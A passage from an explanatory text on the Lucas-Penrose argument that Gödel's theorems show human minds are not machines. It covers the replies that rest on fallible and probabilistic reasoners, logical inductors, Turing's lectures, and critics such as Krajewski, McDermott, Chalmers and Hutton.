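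Premise 3 is the weakest. An author may have good evidence for each statement in a long book and still have good reason to think that at least one of them is false. If we accept every sentence that is at least 95% probable, we may accept two sentences without accepting their conjunction, whose probability may be as low as 90%. A fallible reasoner is therefore not always justified in accepting what follows from its accepted sentences together.

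The argument from C also no longer works when the reasoner assigns probabilities. The closest counterpart to C is a sentence stating that P gives it a probability below 90% today. A logical inductor's probability for such a sentence approaches 90%, and no contradiction follows. A reasoner could thus be highly confident that P is its own program while remaining unsure whether P's probability for this sentence is below 90%.

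Buechner's objection therefore works against Putnam's conclusion for reasoners that hold beliefs with degrees of confidence. It does not help a reasoner that accepts sentences outright, along with all their consequences. Such a reasoner faces the same kind of difficulty as Jeroslow's machines.

### Machines and people that make mistakes

In a 1947 lecture, which Charlesworth quotes, Turing replied to the kind of argument that Lucas and Penrose later made against machines: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems do not determine how much intelligence a machine may show if it is not claimed to be infallible. A machine that makes guesses in addition to proving theorems can assert its own consistency just as Lucas asserts his, with the same risk of being wrong.

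In a lecture of about 1951, which Copeland also quotes, Turing said that a mathematician's power to find entirely new methods unavoidably brings a danger of mistakes. He wanted machines to learn from experience and alter their own instructions. Copeland suggests that Turing thought of a mind as a series of machines, each proving things that its predecessor did not. Gödel told Wang that a single machine can carry out the whole of such a series if the general plan for it is mechanical. That machine would still not have to be a proving machine, since it could also withdraw what earlier machines in the series asserted.

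Allowing a machine to make mistakes is not enough to make it intelligent, since a program that asserts every sentence also makes many mistakes. An inductive machine needs a method for correcting its errors, and Jeroslow and Savelyev showed that even then there are some truths it cannot reach.

Lucas and Penrose's argument also requires people to have more than a guess about their own consistency. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, says the argument may fail either because we are consistent machines but don't know it, or because we are inconsistent machines. He argues that one of these must be true if we are machines, and that Lucas is wrong in both cases. This is his reply to supporters of Lucas who might complain that critics cannot agree on which it is.

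Lucas answered that people's inconsistencies are mistakes, which they give up when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. A machine that prints all the theorems of an inconsistent theory would do that, but a machine that withdraws an assertion when it finds a contradiction behaves as Lucas says people do. Hazen makes the same point by appealing to experimental logics.

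Penrose similarly sets aside mistakes that mathematicians can correct and relies on truths that they regard as unassailable. The computer scientist Drew McDermott doubted that mathematicians can reliably tell the two apart. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Other mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found an error that made it invalid. The theorem itself turned out to be true.

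Penrose's later argument assumes that we know we are sound, supposes that we are some particular machine F, and derives a contradiction. David Chalmers argued that the flaw is the assumption that we know we are sound. Reinhardt's and Carlson's results suggest a narrower problem, because a machine can know that it is truthful but cannot also know which machine it is. The contradiction may therefore show only that we could not know both that we are F and that we are sound. It does not show that we are not F.

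A. Hutton argued from probability theory that people cannot assert their own consistency. He held that the probability that we are inconsistent is above zero, and that flatly claiming to be consistent amounts to a claim of infallibility that no counterargument could shake. This objection applies to Gödel's certain insight and Penrose's unassailable truths, but not to an assertion the speaker is ready to withdraw.

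Lucas replied that we may have to assume our own consistency before we can think at all, just as we assume that nature is uniform. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, having to assume that we are consistent does not make us consistent. If people accept their consistency as they accept the uniformity of nature, they accept it without proof. An inductive machine that asserts Con(T) is in the same position, except that it has an explicit rule for when to withdraw the assertion.
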